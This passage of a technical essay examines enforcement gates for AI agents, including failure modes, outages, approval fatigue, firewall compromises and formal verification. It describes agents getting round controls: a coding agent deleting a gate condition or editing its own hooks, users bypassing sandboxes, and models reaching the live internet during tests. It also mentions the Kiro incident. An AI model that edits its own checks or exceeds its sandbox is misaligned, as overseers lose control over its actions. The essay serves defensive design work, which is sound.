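To test whether it still needs the strike rule, the shop could replay last month's refunds without it and list those that the gate would now block. If there are none, the rule is probably safe to delete. If there are twenty, a manager can read them and decide whether the shop needs a narrower rule. The shop could also compare a sample of the gate's decisions with a manager's judgement of the same requests. That comparison might have exposed the gift-card refunds.

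Replay covers only what people and agents have already tried. *Ajar* (2026), which measures how much unnecessary access defences for agents leave open, points out that the privilege that matters never appears in the log of a harmless run. It therefore tests each defence with calls the agent did not make. The refund gate's owner could likewise test a refund to a stranger's card, a refund larger than the order, and a call with a field the rules do not mention. Someone still has to think of these calls, so the method works best for harms the owner can already describe.

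### Checking the assumptions themselves

The gift-card refund would have been hard to find with most of these methods, because the rule had not changed and the permission was in regular use. The shop could have prevented it by turning the assumption into a condition in the first rule, so that total refunds to a card could not exceed what that card had paid on the order. The gate would then have blocked a $150 refund to a card that had paid $10. This condition also fixes the specification error that let the agent refund $150 on a $30 order.

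Some assumptions cannot be written into a rule, but ordinary code can still test them. A nightly search for orders with more than one payment would have found the first split payment the day after the shop introduced gift cards. A program could also check that every certificate and password the gate uses is valid for at least another month, and that last night's list of replacement cards arrived.

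Many assumptions are hard to notice until a change makes them false, so the best time to look for them is just before the change. Whoever adds gift cards should search the gate's rules for mentions of payments or cards, then run some made-up gift card orders through the gate. This takes an hour or two, but the person has to know that the gate exists and that it depends on how customers pay.

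## Gates that crash, fail open or are switched off

A gate with the right rules protects nothing while it is broken or switched off. Suppose the shop's database stops responding, and the agent requests a $350 refund during the outage. The gate can't check whether a manager has approved the refund, so it can either fail closed and refuse it or fail open and let it through. If the shop never chose between the two, the outcome depends on how a programmer happened to handle database errors.

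### The cost of each choice

Consider a gate that receives one million actions a day and works 99.9% of the time. If its failures come at random moments, they affect:

1,000,000 × (1 − 0.999) = 1,000 actions a day

A gate that fails open lets every action through unchecked, and one that fails closed refuses every action. Most actions are legitimate, so failing closed produces more wrong decisions. Suppose 1,000 actions a day reach a gate while it is down, and one in 1,000 is forbidden. Failing open would admit about one forbidden action a day, while failing closed would refuse about 999 legitimate ones.

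Let p be the share of forbidden actions among those that arrive during a failure. Failing open costs less when:

p × (cost of a false admission) < (1 − p) × (cost of a false refusal)

If a wrongly paid refund costs the shop $350 and a wrongful refusal costs $5 in staff time, the better way to fail depends on p, the probability that a refund should be refused. With p at 0.001, failing open costs about $0.35 per action and failing closed about $5. Failing closed becomes cheaper once p exceeds 5 ÷ 355, or about 1.4%. An attacker who notices the failure, or can cause it, will send as many requests as possible while it lasts, and p could then be far higher. The fail-open design that Reddy and colleagues used on a benchmark would therefore be a bad choice for real refunds.

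The daily average also doesn't show how long each failure lasts. Availability of 99.9% allows 86 seconds of failure every day or one outage of nearly nine hours a year. The long outage is worse whether the gate fails closed, because customers can't try again a minute later, or open, because attackers have time to discover that it is down.

### Google Cloud, June 12, 2025

Google's cloud services use a program called Service Control to check requests against policies and quotas, which are limits on how much a customer may use. On June 12, 2025, it crashed around the world. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints Google's incident report for the users of Ventrata's own checkout, which the outage had disrupted. The failure developed in five steps:

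1. On May 29, Google added a new quota check to Service Control and released the code one region at a time. The code would run only when a policy called for it, and no policy did yet, so the rollout revealed no problem.
2. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the policy database. Replication copied it worldwide within seconds.
3. Service Control read the blank fields in every region. The new code could not handle a missing value, so the program crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.
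4. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. Google had built an off switch for the new check, and they had applied it everywhere within 40 minutes.
5. In some large regions, so many copies of the program restarted together that they overloaded the database. One region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

Customers' requests failed because the program that had to approve them was not running. The outage also took down Google's status service, so the company's first public report came about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers also ran their monitoring on Google Cloud and could not tell what was wrong.

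### Cloudflare, December 5, 2025

Cloudflare's outage began during the increase in how much of each request its firewall could read. Cloudflare gives this sequence:

1. Engineers released the larger limit gradually and noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules did not support it. Customers' traffic didn't need the tool, so they decided to turn it off.
2. The tool relied on a rule with the action "execute", which makes the firewall run a second set of rules. Engineers disabled that rule with a killswitch. They had used the killswitch before, but never on an "execute" rule.
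3. The command went out through a system that reaches every server within seconds.
4. The firewall correctly skipped the test rules, but a later line of code expected a result from them. It found nothing there and failed.
5. From 08:47 UTC, affected sites returned errors to almost every request. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50, and traffic had recovered by 09:12.

The failure affected customers who were on Cloudflare's older proxy and used its managed firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of the HTTP traffic Cloudflare served. The faulty line had been in the code for years. Cloudflare points out that languages with strong type systems prevent this kind of error, and that its newer proxy, written in Rust, did not have it. But changing the language did not prevent all outages. An unhandled error in the Rust proxy had caused a longer one on November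 18.

### Why staged rollouts did not help

Both companies release new software in stages so that a fault shows up in a small part of the network first. Google's staged release didn't expose the fault because the faulty code ran only when a policy used it, and none of the policies that existed in late May did. Waiting longer between stages would have made no difference. By the time a policy used the code, it was in every region, and the policy reached all of them at once.

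Google writes in its report that a feature flag would have been a better precaution. This setting would have kept the new code off until engineers enabled it region by region. According to Google, that would have caught the problem before customers were affected.

Cloudflare used its gradual system to roll out the larger reading limit, but it didn't use that system for the command to disable the test tool, because it counted the command as configuration. A setting that changes which code runs can be as dangerous as new code. If Cloudflare had first sent the command to 1% of the affected traffic, the same bug would have hit about 0.28% of its total traffic for 25 minutes, instead of 28%.

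Companies have good reasons to replicate policy instantly. Google's customers have worldwide quotas, and a firewall rule against a newly published attack is most valuable in its first hours. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), its plan after the two outages, concludes that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but rarely necessary.

After an outage in 2019, Cloudflare promised to release firewall rules in stages, except in emergencies (Graham-Cumming, 2019, *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*). The two failures in 2025 came from a data file and a control setting, which the 2019 fix did not cover and which could still be released quickly.

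### The promise to fail open

After these outages, both companies promised to make their systems fail open more often. Google said it would separate Service Control's functions so that the service could still handle requests when a check failed. Cloudflare said a system with a corrupt configuration file would revert to a known good state or pass traffic without scoring it, though some services might let customers choose to fail closed.

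Failing open makes most sense for checks that have little to do with security. If Google can't check quotas for half an hour, allowing all requests may let some customers use too much, but refusing them all would stop every customer's business. Failing open also makes some sense for a web firewall, since most visitors are harmless and the site should have its own defences.

That argument is much weaker for permissions. A service that fails open on a permission check may give a stranger someone else's data, and restoring the check afterwards doesn't undo that. Separating Service Control's functions would let Google fail open on quotas and closed on permissions, but Google doesn't distinguish between them in its published promise. Poor error handling is also a security risk. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists the mishandling of exceptional conditions as one of OWASP's ten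 ranked categories.

The sites behind a firewall may be weaker than their owners think. During the November outage, some customers routed their traffic around Cloudflare to get back online. Aaron Turner of IANS Research told Krebs on Security (2025) that several high-profile sites did this for about eight hours. Their developers might have neglected some flaws because the firewall had always blocked attacks that exploited them, and criminals could see from public address records that the sites were no longer behind it.

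That episode also weakens the case for failing closed, because the owner of a gate that refuses everything has a strong reason to remove it. Cloudflare had restored most traffic after about three hours, so some sites went without the firewall for longer than the main outage lasted.

"Open" and "closed" can also be hard to tell apart. In November, a database change more than doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's bot detector reads, taking it past a fixed limit. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, describes different effects of the same file:

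| Part of Cloudflare | What happened | Effect on visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Newer proxy | It returned errors | They could not load the site |
| Older proxy | It gave every request a bot score of zero | Sites that blocked bots refused real people, and sites that ignored the score worked normally |
| Access, a login service | Most new logins failed | They could not enter protected applications, though existing sessions continued |

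The older proxy kept running with a default score of zero, which marks a request as a bot. For many customers it therefore failed closed, although running on a default looks like failing open. Whoever picks a default has to check how the rules will treat it.

### What Cloudflare changed

By spring 2026, Cloudflare had adopted a more careful policy than it first promised. If a system receives a configuration it can't read, it keeps using the last good one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If that is impossible, it fails open or closed, depending on what engineers decided when they reviewed that case.

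Cloudflare also built Snapstone, a system that releases configuration changes gradually, monitors the servers and reverses a change that causes trouble. Teams could do this before, but it took each of them a lot of work and many did not. Most internal configuration changes no longer reach the whole network instantly. For some services, separate copies now handle different groups of customers, and updates go to free customers first. Cloudflare says this work would have prevented both outages. The claim is plausible because the changes address the causes of those outages, but the next failure may have a different cause.

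Using old data is safe only for facts that change slowly. During a short failure, the refund gate could keep using yesterday's list of managers, but not yesterday's refund history, which would miss any refund paid since then. For refunds, the gate should fail closed, because a customer can wait an hour but a fraudulent payment may be impossible to recover. A limit on how often the agent checks the courier's website could fail open with little risk.

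### Log-only mode

Owners also weaken gates on purpose. Many firewalls can run a rule in log-only mode, which records what the rule would have blocked but blocks nothing. This is a good way to find false refusals before they affect anyone, but the log can look much like that of a working gate. If the shop left the refund gate in this mode after a trial, the false claim that a manager had approved the coffee machine refund would produce a log entry marked "would block", but the shop would still pay the $350.

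A log-only rule can still do damage, because the gate has to run it. On July 2, 2019, Cloudflare released a new rule in log-only mode to every server at once. The rule contained a search pattern that could take a huge number of steps. Graham-Cumming shows that even a simplified version needs 23 steps to match "x=x", and 555 steps when twenty x's follow the equals sign. The real pattern used up the servers' processing power, and Cloudflare lost about 80% of its traffic. The tests before release had checked whether the rule matched the right requests, but not how much processing it required.

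### Emergency overrides

Cloudflare's engineers ended the 2019 outage by switching off the whole firewall worldwide. It stayed off from 14:07 to 14:52 while they found and tested a fix. Customers were therefore without the firewall for 45 minutes, longer than the 27-minute outage itself, although Cloudflare's other protections kept working.

The override was also slow to start. The team identified the firewall as the cause at 14:00, but the outage had disabled the login system that protected Cloudflare's own control panel. Some engineers had also lost their access because they rarely used the panel, and few had practised the bypass. In both of its 2025 outages, Cloudflare's security controls similarly kept staff from the tools they needed.

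Cloudflare uses the term "break glass" for procedures that give certain people extra privileges in an emergency. Such a procedure has to work when the normal gate is down, so it can't depend on that gate and can also be used to get around it. Cloudflare has built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 important services and made them available to more people. More than 200 employees practised with them in a drill on April 7, 2026. The wider access and practice should shorten the next outage, but more people's mistakes or stolen passwords could now get past the controls.

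A narrow override reduces the risk. Google's off switch disabled one quota check and left the rest of Service Control in place, while Cloudflare's command in 2019 removed every firewall rule for every customer. In the December outage, the killswitch itself triggered the bug, which is another reason to test overrides as thoroughly as the gate. An override should also expire automatically, because staff who restore service in the middle of the night may forget to turn the protection back on.

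### Exceptions that swallow the rule

Coding agents ask for permission so often that many users write exceptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. It also reports that 5% had a rule allowing any command, and another 43% had a rule allowing a whole programming language, such as Python. A language-wide rule is nearly as broad, since a Python program can delete files or send them anywhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

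Makers of coding agents sometimes encourage users to bypass the sandbox. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. When a sandbox blocks a command, many tools offer to rerun it outside the sandbox. The sandbox often blocks legitimate work, such as building a project, so users see this offer repeatedly and some turn the sandbox off.

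An exception can also allow more than the user expects. Zhong and colleagues note that attackers have used the arguments of allowlisted commands to write files and run their own code. People post about disasters rather than uneventful sessions, so their reports can't be used to estimate the risk per session. In 40% of the harmful cases where the outcome was known, the user could not fully undo the damage.

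*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how an "always allow" button reduces user fatigue but silently widens what the tool can do without asking. A user clicks it with the command on the screen in mind, but the rule also applies to commands nobody has seen yet.

### Approval prompts

When a prompt asks a person to approve each action, the gate depends on that person's attention. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported earlier in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high rate does not prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if only one in a hundred concerned a dangerous command. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which is more telling because it shows that they do push back when they have something substantial to read.

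A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see whether people refuse it. A research company did this for Anthropic with 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through, the company replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

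The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose and may have been less careful. Anthropic also published the result to support its switch to a default "auto mode", in which a classifier replaces most of the prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People had stopped only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their approval to the classifier would have blocked only six more.

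The classifier did somewhat worse on real mistakes, missing 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, according to Anthropic's earlier post. Anthropic said that version was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and the company still recommends human review for important changes to live systems.

Auto mode also limits two of the weaknesses above. It suspends the user's broadest exceptions, which would otherwise let commands skip the classifier. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it sensibly fails closed by ending the process instead.

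*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar but smaller change among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Fatigue could explain this, but the agents' code may also have improved, or reviewers may have learned what to expect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

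Asking users for approval less often helps only if the system still asks about the risky actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated sessions of ten tasks in which each prompt made the user more likely to approve the next one. When the system asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, and 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions that no longer triggered a prompt. The fatigue effect is an assumption, and changing it alters which policy does best, so the percentages are weak evidence about real users.

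The refund gate's second rule has the same weakness because it depends on a manager's approval. A manager can read three large refund requests a day, but will probably approve nearly everything if there are two hundred, and the gate will let those refunds through. The shop should raise the limit for routine cases it can check by rule, and show the manager the order, the card used to pay and earlier refunds instead of a bare "Allow?". It could also occasionally insert an obviously bad request to test whether the manager catches it.

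### Amazon's misconfigured role

In December 2025, part of AWS failed after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, change it. The Financial Times reported a 13-hour interruption, according to The Standard. Amazon disputed the report's emphasis. It said that the disruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions, and that user error, specifically a misconfigured role, caused it, not AI.

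Amazon's account means that the role allowed something the access controls should have blocked. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the tools reportedly had an operator's permissions and that nobody had to review their changes first. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script could have caused the same damage with that role. The tool still matters, because giving an agent a role means relying on the role's limits whenever the agent makes a mistake. Amazon's fixes included mandatory peer review for production access, which should help if reviewers check the changes carefully.

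### Anthropic's open test environments

A gate can also be missing when everyone believes it is there. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests that an outside partner built for Anthropic's models. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access. Because the two companies had misunderstood each other, the test machines were connected to the live internet without either company knowing.

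Anthropic found the error in July 2026, when it reviewed its records after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. It first identified three cases in which a model had reached real systems, and later found a fourth from January, so the fault had gone unnoticed for about six months. It believes none of the four would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic's new rules for testers require a sandbox with no internet access by default, where the only permitted connection is to the model. Someone must verify the configuration before every evaluation. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet instead of saying that it can't. For its own evaluations, Anthropic added a monitor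 that blocks the action and alerts a person if a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online.

The check before each run matters most, because nobody complains about an open connection. The shop could test its refund gate the same way by sending it a $10,000 refund request every hour on a dummy order with no real card. If the gate allows that request, whether because it has crashed, is in log-only mode or has an override still in force, the shop can stop all refunds until someone finds out why.

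## Attacks on the enforcement layer itself

An attacker who breaks into the machine that runs the refund gate could add a rule that allows any refund to one bank card. The gate would keep running and handle other refunds correctly. It would still refuse the hourly $10,000 test refund, and its log would record each theft as a permitted refund. This attack violates the last condition of the guarantee, that nobody unauthorised can change the gate, its rules or its facts.

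### Why attackers want the gate

A gate has to parse input from untrusted sources. A web application firewall, for example, parses every request to the site, including malformed ones, so anyone with an internet connection can try to exploit a bug in its parser. This complicates the earlier advice that a gate should read requests as fully as the application does. Supporting another format lets the gate check more of what it receives, but also adds code for attackers to probe.

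Gates also tend to have broad permissions, as Capital One's firewall did. An attacker who controls a gate can decide every request it handles, rather than reaching only what a particular route around it leads to.

Anderson's first requirement, that the monitor be tamper-proof, applies to everything in the trusted computing base. For a firewall, that includes the code that compares packets with rules, the operating system, the software that starts the device, and any other program with enough privilege to alter these. A serious flaw in any one of them is enough for an attacker to tamper with the monitor.

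### How often security devices are the way in

Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual study of data breaches, covers more than 22,000 breaches. Excluding errors and insider misuse, 31% began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier. Those flaws were in all kinds of software.

Network devices, which include firewalls, remote-access gateways and ordinary routers, were involved in 5% of breaches where Verizon knew what had been attacked, up from 1.5% the year before. Verizon had originally published the earlier figure as 0.3%, before it moved remote-access cases into this category. A device can be involved in a breach without being how the attacker got in.

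The 2025 edition offers another measure. According to SecurityWeek, devices at the edge of the network, including remote-access gateways, were the target in 22% of cases where attackers exploited a flaw, up from 3%. As exploited flaws began 20% of breaches in that edition, a rough estimate is:

0.22 × 0.20 ≈ 0.044, or about 4% of breaches

That is nearly three times the newer edition's 1.5% for the same year, so the result depends heavily on how Verizon classifies each device.

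Verizon also studied how more than 13,000 organisations repaired flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, using a list kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. They fully repaired only 26% of the listed flaws found on their systems, and the median time for a full repair was 43 days. A year earlier, the figures were 38% and 32 days. Edge devices did better in that earlier year, with about 54% of their flaws fully repaired. Owners seem to give these devices priority, but they still left nearly half the flaws unrepaired on at least some devices.

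Mandiant, a security company within Google, based *M-Trends 2026* (2026) on more than 500,000 hours of its investigations. Attackers got in by exploiting a catalogued software flaw in 32% of the 2025 cases where Mandiant could identify the method. That figure covers all software, and the three flaws attackers used most were in business applications from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, not in security devices.

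Faster repairs would help only up to a point. Mandiant estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before manufacturers released fixes. Intruders on edge devices can also be hard to find, because many of these devices can't run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that intrusions using one stealthy program, often installed on such devices, lasted 393 days on average, while many companies delete their logs after 90 days.

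Both publishers sell security services, and their samples depend on who calls for help or shares data. In the *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) from Rapid7, another vendor, exploited flaws began only 24.6% of incidents, while valid accounts without multi-factor authentication accounted for 43.9%. By Verizon's numbers, security and network devices together are involved in perhaps one breach in twenty, but they can still take up much of a defender's time. Eclypsium (2026), also a security vendor, quotes JPMorganChase's security chief as saying that half of the critical flaws the bank dealt with in a year were on devices at the edge of its network.

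### Cisco's firewalls

On September 25, 2025, CISA gave US federal agencies until the end of the next day to check their public-facing Cisco firewalls for intruders. Its emergency directive, *ED 25-03*, describes a widespread campaign against Cisco's Adaptive Security Appliances. The attackers exploited previously unknown flaws to run their own programs on the firewalls without logging in, and altered the read-only memory so that their access survived restarts and upgrades.

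According to NCSC New Zealand's *FIRESTARTER Malware affecting Cisco ASA and FTD* (2026), one of the flaws, rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity, was in the web server that the firewall runs for remote-access users. Packet filtering doesn't need that web server, but the same product also provides remote access, so every firewall that offered the service relied on the server's code being secure.

CISA told agencies to list all their affected Cisco devices and send it a copy of the memory of each public-facing appliance. If the analysis found an intruder, the agency had to disconnect the firewall from the network but leave it switched on. Otherwise, agencies had to retire hardware whose support ended by September 30 and install Cisco's fixes on newer devices by September 26. They also had to apply later updates within 48 hours of release, whereas the median organisation takes 43 days.

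Those fixes did not remove every intruder. In April 2026, CISA announced that the attackers had another way to stay on the firewalls. It warned that with malware called FIRESTARTER, they could return to a patched device without exploiting the original flaws again. The malware was in the base operating system, beneath the firewall software, and survived the upgrade to the September releases (Cisco, 2026). According to Cisco, the attackers first broke in before customers had installed the fixes. Field Effect's *FIRESTARTER backdoor persists on Cisco firewalls after patching* (2026) reports that investigators found the malware on a firewall protecting a federal civilian agency.

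An update replaces only part of the trusted computing base. If an intruder has changed a layer the update doesn't replace, the corrected firewall program still runs on software the intruder altered. Cisco's Firepower models have Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the device, and CISA wrote that Secure Boot would detect the altered memory found in 2025. But FIRESTARTER affected Firepower devices too, so passing that check did not make the device trustworthy.

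### Fortinet's web application firewall

In November 2025, Fortinet published an advisory on CVE-2025-64446, a flaw in its FortiWeb firewall that attackers were already exploiting. The flaw let an outsider with no account run administrator commands on the device. The attacker could then change the rules that protect the website behind the firewall, or create an account to use later.

Fortinet fixed the flaw with an upgrade and advised customers who couldn't install it immediately to turn off web access on the device's internet-facing connections. It also told them to search their settings and logs for unexpected changes and unfamiliar administrator accounts. The search matters as much as the upgrade, because upgrading doesn't delete an account that an attacker has already created.

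### When the agent can change the rules

An AI agent may be able to change its gate without breaking into anything. Developers often keep the gate's rules in a file on the machine where the agent works, under the same user account. Some build the gate from hooks, which are commands that the agent's software runs automatically before or after each action. The hooks are usually listed in a settings file. If the agent can write to these files, the gate works only as long as the agent doesn't edit them.

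Suppose the shop asks a coding agent to find out why refunds to replacement cards keep failing. The agent traces the refusals to the card condition in the gate's first rule, deletes the condition, confirms that the refunds now work and reports that the problem is solved. A hurried employee might make the same dangerous repair. The agent can make this edit without any bad intent, and a prompt injection could also lead it to do so.

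The shop could add a rule against editing the rules, but matching the text of shell commands is too unreliable to enforce it. The operating system should block those edits instead.

Makers of coding tools have fixed several flaws of this kind. According to Cursor's advisory for CVE-2025-54135, versions before 1.3.9 let an agent write some sensitive settings files without the user's approval. According to Anthropic's advisory for CVE-2026-25725, Claude Code's sandbox failed in one case to protect one of the tool's own settings files. Both companies meant to protect their tools' settings but missed a case.

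The rules file is the most obvious thing to protect, but an agent could also disable the gate by changing the gate's program, a library the program loads, or the setting that starts it.

An agent's access to the gate can also be indirect. A coding agent might have no access to the live gate but be allowed to change the company's shared code, from which an automatic process rebuilds the gate every night. Unless a person reviews those changes, the agent can rewrite the gate with a few hours' delay. An owner checking what an agent can write should therefore trace each file back to its source.

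### What protection costs

Four measures make a gate harder to tamper with:

| Measure | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process and account | The agent editing or stopping the gate | One more service to run and update |
| Signed policy | Rule changes by anyone without the signing key | Guarding the key, and slower changes |
| Read-only configuration | Rule changes while the gate is running | A new release for every change |
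| Smaller gate | Attacks through features the gate doesn't need | Doing without those features or running them elsewhere |

An agent's gate should first be given a separate account, because the other measures depend on it. For example, a signature is useless if the agent can replace the program that checks it. The separation fails if the agent has an administrator's password, because it can then act as the gate's account. Running the gate on a separate machine gives better protection, since the agent and the gate then don't share an operating system, but it costs more.

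Sending each call to another process adds a small delay, usually trivial compared with the time a model takes to write the call. The larger drawback is that refunds will stop whenever the new service crashes.

The policy's owner signs each version using a secret key stored away from the gate. The gate has only the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them, and it refuses any policy that fails the check. It should also refuse a version older than the one it has. Otherwise, someone could restore the shop's policy from the courier strike, which has a $500 limit and a valid signature. Signing moves the risk to the secret key, and the Storm-0558 intrusion shows how much damage a stolen key can do. Signing can also delay an urgent correction if the only person with the key is unavailable.

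Read-only configuration is simpler because there is no key to guard. The owner builds the rules into each release of the gate and gives the running program no way to alter them. But "read-only" restricts only ordinary programs, and the attackers on Cisco's firewalls changed memory labeled read-only. The method also can't protect data that has to change, such as the shop's refund history, which grows all day. For that data, the shop needs narrow permissions that let the payment system add refunds and the managers' software add approvals, but don't let the agent write either.

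A smaller gate has fewer places for a flaw. The refund gate reads three fields and a few tables, so its code could be short enough for one person to review in an afternoon. But the gate also depends on the database and operating system beneath it, which are far larger. This is one reason researchers have built small operating-system kernels and proved them correct.

Removing features also has drawbacks. If a company moves remote access off its firewall and onto a separate device, a flaw in the remote-access software no longer gives an attacker access to the firewall's rules. But the company then has two devices to update, and an intruder on the separate device may still reach machines inside the network. An enforcement layer that reads fewer formats will also refuse some legitimate requests.

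To check for tampering, the shop can have another machine compare the gate's rules with an approved copy every hour. This would reveal the extra rule for the thief's bank card, though someone in full control of the gate could make it return the old rules to that machine. CISA avoided relying on the firewalls' own reports by analysing copies of their memory, which takes skills that few shops have.

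It is easier to limit what a compromised gate can do. If a payment company caps a shop's refunds at $5,000 a day and the gate's credential can't raise the cap, a thief who controls the gate can steal at most $5,000 a day through refunds.

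## What formal verification of a gate proves and what it assumes

Several of the failures described so far look like things a proof could have prevented, and AI has made proofs much cheaper in the past year. But as Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out, people mean very different things when they call software "formally verified". Someone who says it of a gate could be making any of these claims:

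- The policy has a particular property. For example, the rules never allow a refund of more than $200 without a manager's approval.
- The engine, which is the program that applies the rules to each request, always applies them correctly.
- The whole system is safe, so the shop never pays a refund it would regret.

A solver can often prove a claim about a policy in under a second, whereas proving an engine correct used to take experts years. Nobody can prove the claim about the whole system until someone defines, in terms a machine can check, which refunds the shop would regret.

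### Asking a solver about the refund gate

To use a solver, the owner first writes the rules as a formula. Let a be the amount of the new refund and p the total of earlier refunds on the order. C is true if the money goes to the card that paid, and M is true if the approvals table holds a manager's approval for that order and amount. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the gate's two rules become:

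allowed = (C ∧ p + a ≤ 200) ∨ (C ∧ M ∧ p + a > 200)

Suppose the person who wrote the second rule was thinking of customers with replacement cards, and put an "or" where the owner wanted an "and":

allowed = (C ∧ p + a ≤ 200) ∨ ((C ∨ M) ∧ p + a > 200)

The owner wants no refund above $200 to go out without approval, so the question for the solver is whether any refund breaks that requirement:

allowed ∧ a > 200 ∧ ¬M

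The solver finds one, such as a = 350, p = 0, C true and M false. This is the coffee machine refund from the email that falsely claimed approval. The faulty rule allows it because the money goes to the right card.

After changing "or" back to "and", the owner runs the solver again and gets another counterexample, a = 350 and p = −150. The new total is exactly $200, so the first rule allows the refund. The solver can return a negative p because nothing in the formula rules it out. Once the owner adds the condition p ≥ 0, no solution exists, which proves that neither rule can allow the refund in question. The first rule now requires a ≤ 200, and the second requires M.

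Testing could not easily have given the same assurance. If a and p can each take a million values (every cent up to $10,000), there are four trillion cases, counting the combinations of C and M, and testing them all at a million per second would take 46 days. The solver works on the inequalities themselves, so its result holds for amounts of any size.

The proof assumes that the shop's database keeps p ≥ 0. If a clerk corrects a mistake by entering a refund of −$150, the real gate could pay $350 without approval. The database should therefore reject negative entries.

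The proof also doesn't rule out harmful refunds. Suppose a manager approves $350 for a broken coffee machine. The payment system pays, but its reply gets lost, so the agent sends the same call again. The approval is still in the table, so the second rule matches again and the customer receives $700 in total. Both refunds had an approval, as the proof requires. The owner wanted each approval to cover only one refund, but nobody had written that down as a property. To fix this, the gate can mark the approval as used in the same database step that records the refund.

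### Zelkova and Cedar

Amazon's Zelkova uses solvers to answer this kind of question about AWS customers' access policies. It turns a policy into a formula and checks, for example, whether a stranger could read files in a storage bucket. It can also compare two policies by looking for a request that one allows and the other denies, much as Progent does before it accepts a new policy.

Amazon has already written the standard checks, so customers don't have to write any formulas for them. These checks work well for mistakes that nearly everyone wants to avoid, such as making private files public, but less well for anything specific to one company. Capital One's storage would probably have passed a check for public access in 2019, since the intruder used the firewall's own role.

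Cedar, the policy language AWS uses for its agent gate, makes such analysis easier. Its designers kept the language simple enough that a solver can, in principle, always settle whether two policies allow the same requests. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how they also modeled Cedar's engine in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved seven properties of the model. One is that a matching prohibition always overrides a permission. Another is that the order of the rules never changes the decision, so a Cedar policy can't have the shadowed rules that Al-Shaer and colleagues found in firewalls.

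Even a correct engine can allow what a rule's author meant to forbid. If evaluating a Cedar rule causes an error, the engine ignores that rule. Suppose the shop forbids refunds on orders marked "disputed" but misspells the field's name in the rule. The rule then causes an error on every order, so the engine ignores it and disputed refunds go through. Cedar has a validator that catches such mistakes by comparing the rules with a list of the fields that exist. Disselkoen and colleagues proved that a policy the validator accepts causes no type errors. The proof assumes that requests match the list.

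These proofs apply to the Lean model, which has 1,673 lines. Customers use a separate engine written in Rust, whose main components have 15,693 lines. Disselkoen and colleagues considered running the Lean version itself, but Lean has few libraries and few programmers know it. They instead use differential testing, generating millions of random policies and requests every day and comparing the two versions' answers. They also test some properties of the Rust code directly, especially in parts that have no Lean model, such as the parser.

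| Method | Bugs found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the model | 4 | The validator could run forever |
| Comparing the Rust code with the model | 10 | The Rust code accepted octal numbers in internet addresses |
| Testing properties of the Rust code | 11 | The parser misread some text patterns |

The octal bug can make a gate misread a request. Some software reads "010" as ten and other software reads it as eight, so a rule written for one machine might apply to another.

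Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their testing missed. One was the validator's endless loop, which random inputs had almost no chance of triggering but the proof work caught. Another was in the Rust code for "in", the operation that decides whether a user belongs to a group. Many access rules depend on it, and the random tests never produced an input that exposed the error. The proofs about the model were correct, but customers run the Rust code, not the model. The developers have fixed all nine bugs.

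### What AgentCore checks

In AgentCore, AWS's gate for agents, an owner can write rules in Cedar or describe them in English and have the service generate candidate rules. The service checks these against the tools' descriptions, so a rule can't refer to a field that doesn't exist. It then uses automated reasoning to flag rules that allow too much, allow too little or have conditions that nothing can meet. This should catch errors like the discount rule for quantities "at least 100 or below 100".

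A solver can find such faults because they are visible in the rule itself. It can't compare the rule with an English sentence, because the sentence isn't a formula. The AWS rule that wrongly refuses refunds of exactly $500 would pass, because nothing about it looks wrong on its own. The faulty "or" in the refund gate would probably have passed for the same reason. The solver found it only because the owner had stated a separate requirement to test the rule against.

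### VeriGuard's unverified input

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, extend proof to policies in ordinary program code. Their system takes a request in plain language and works as follows:

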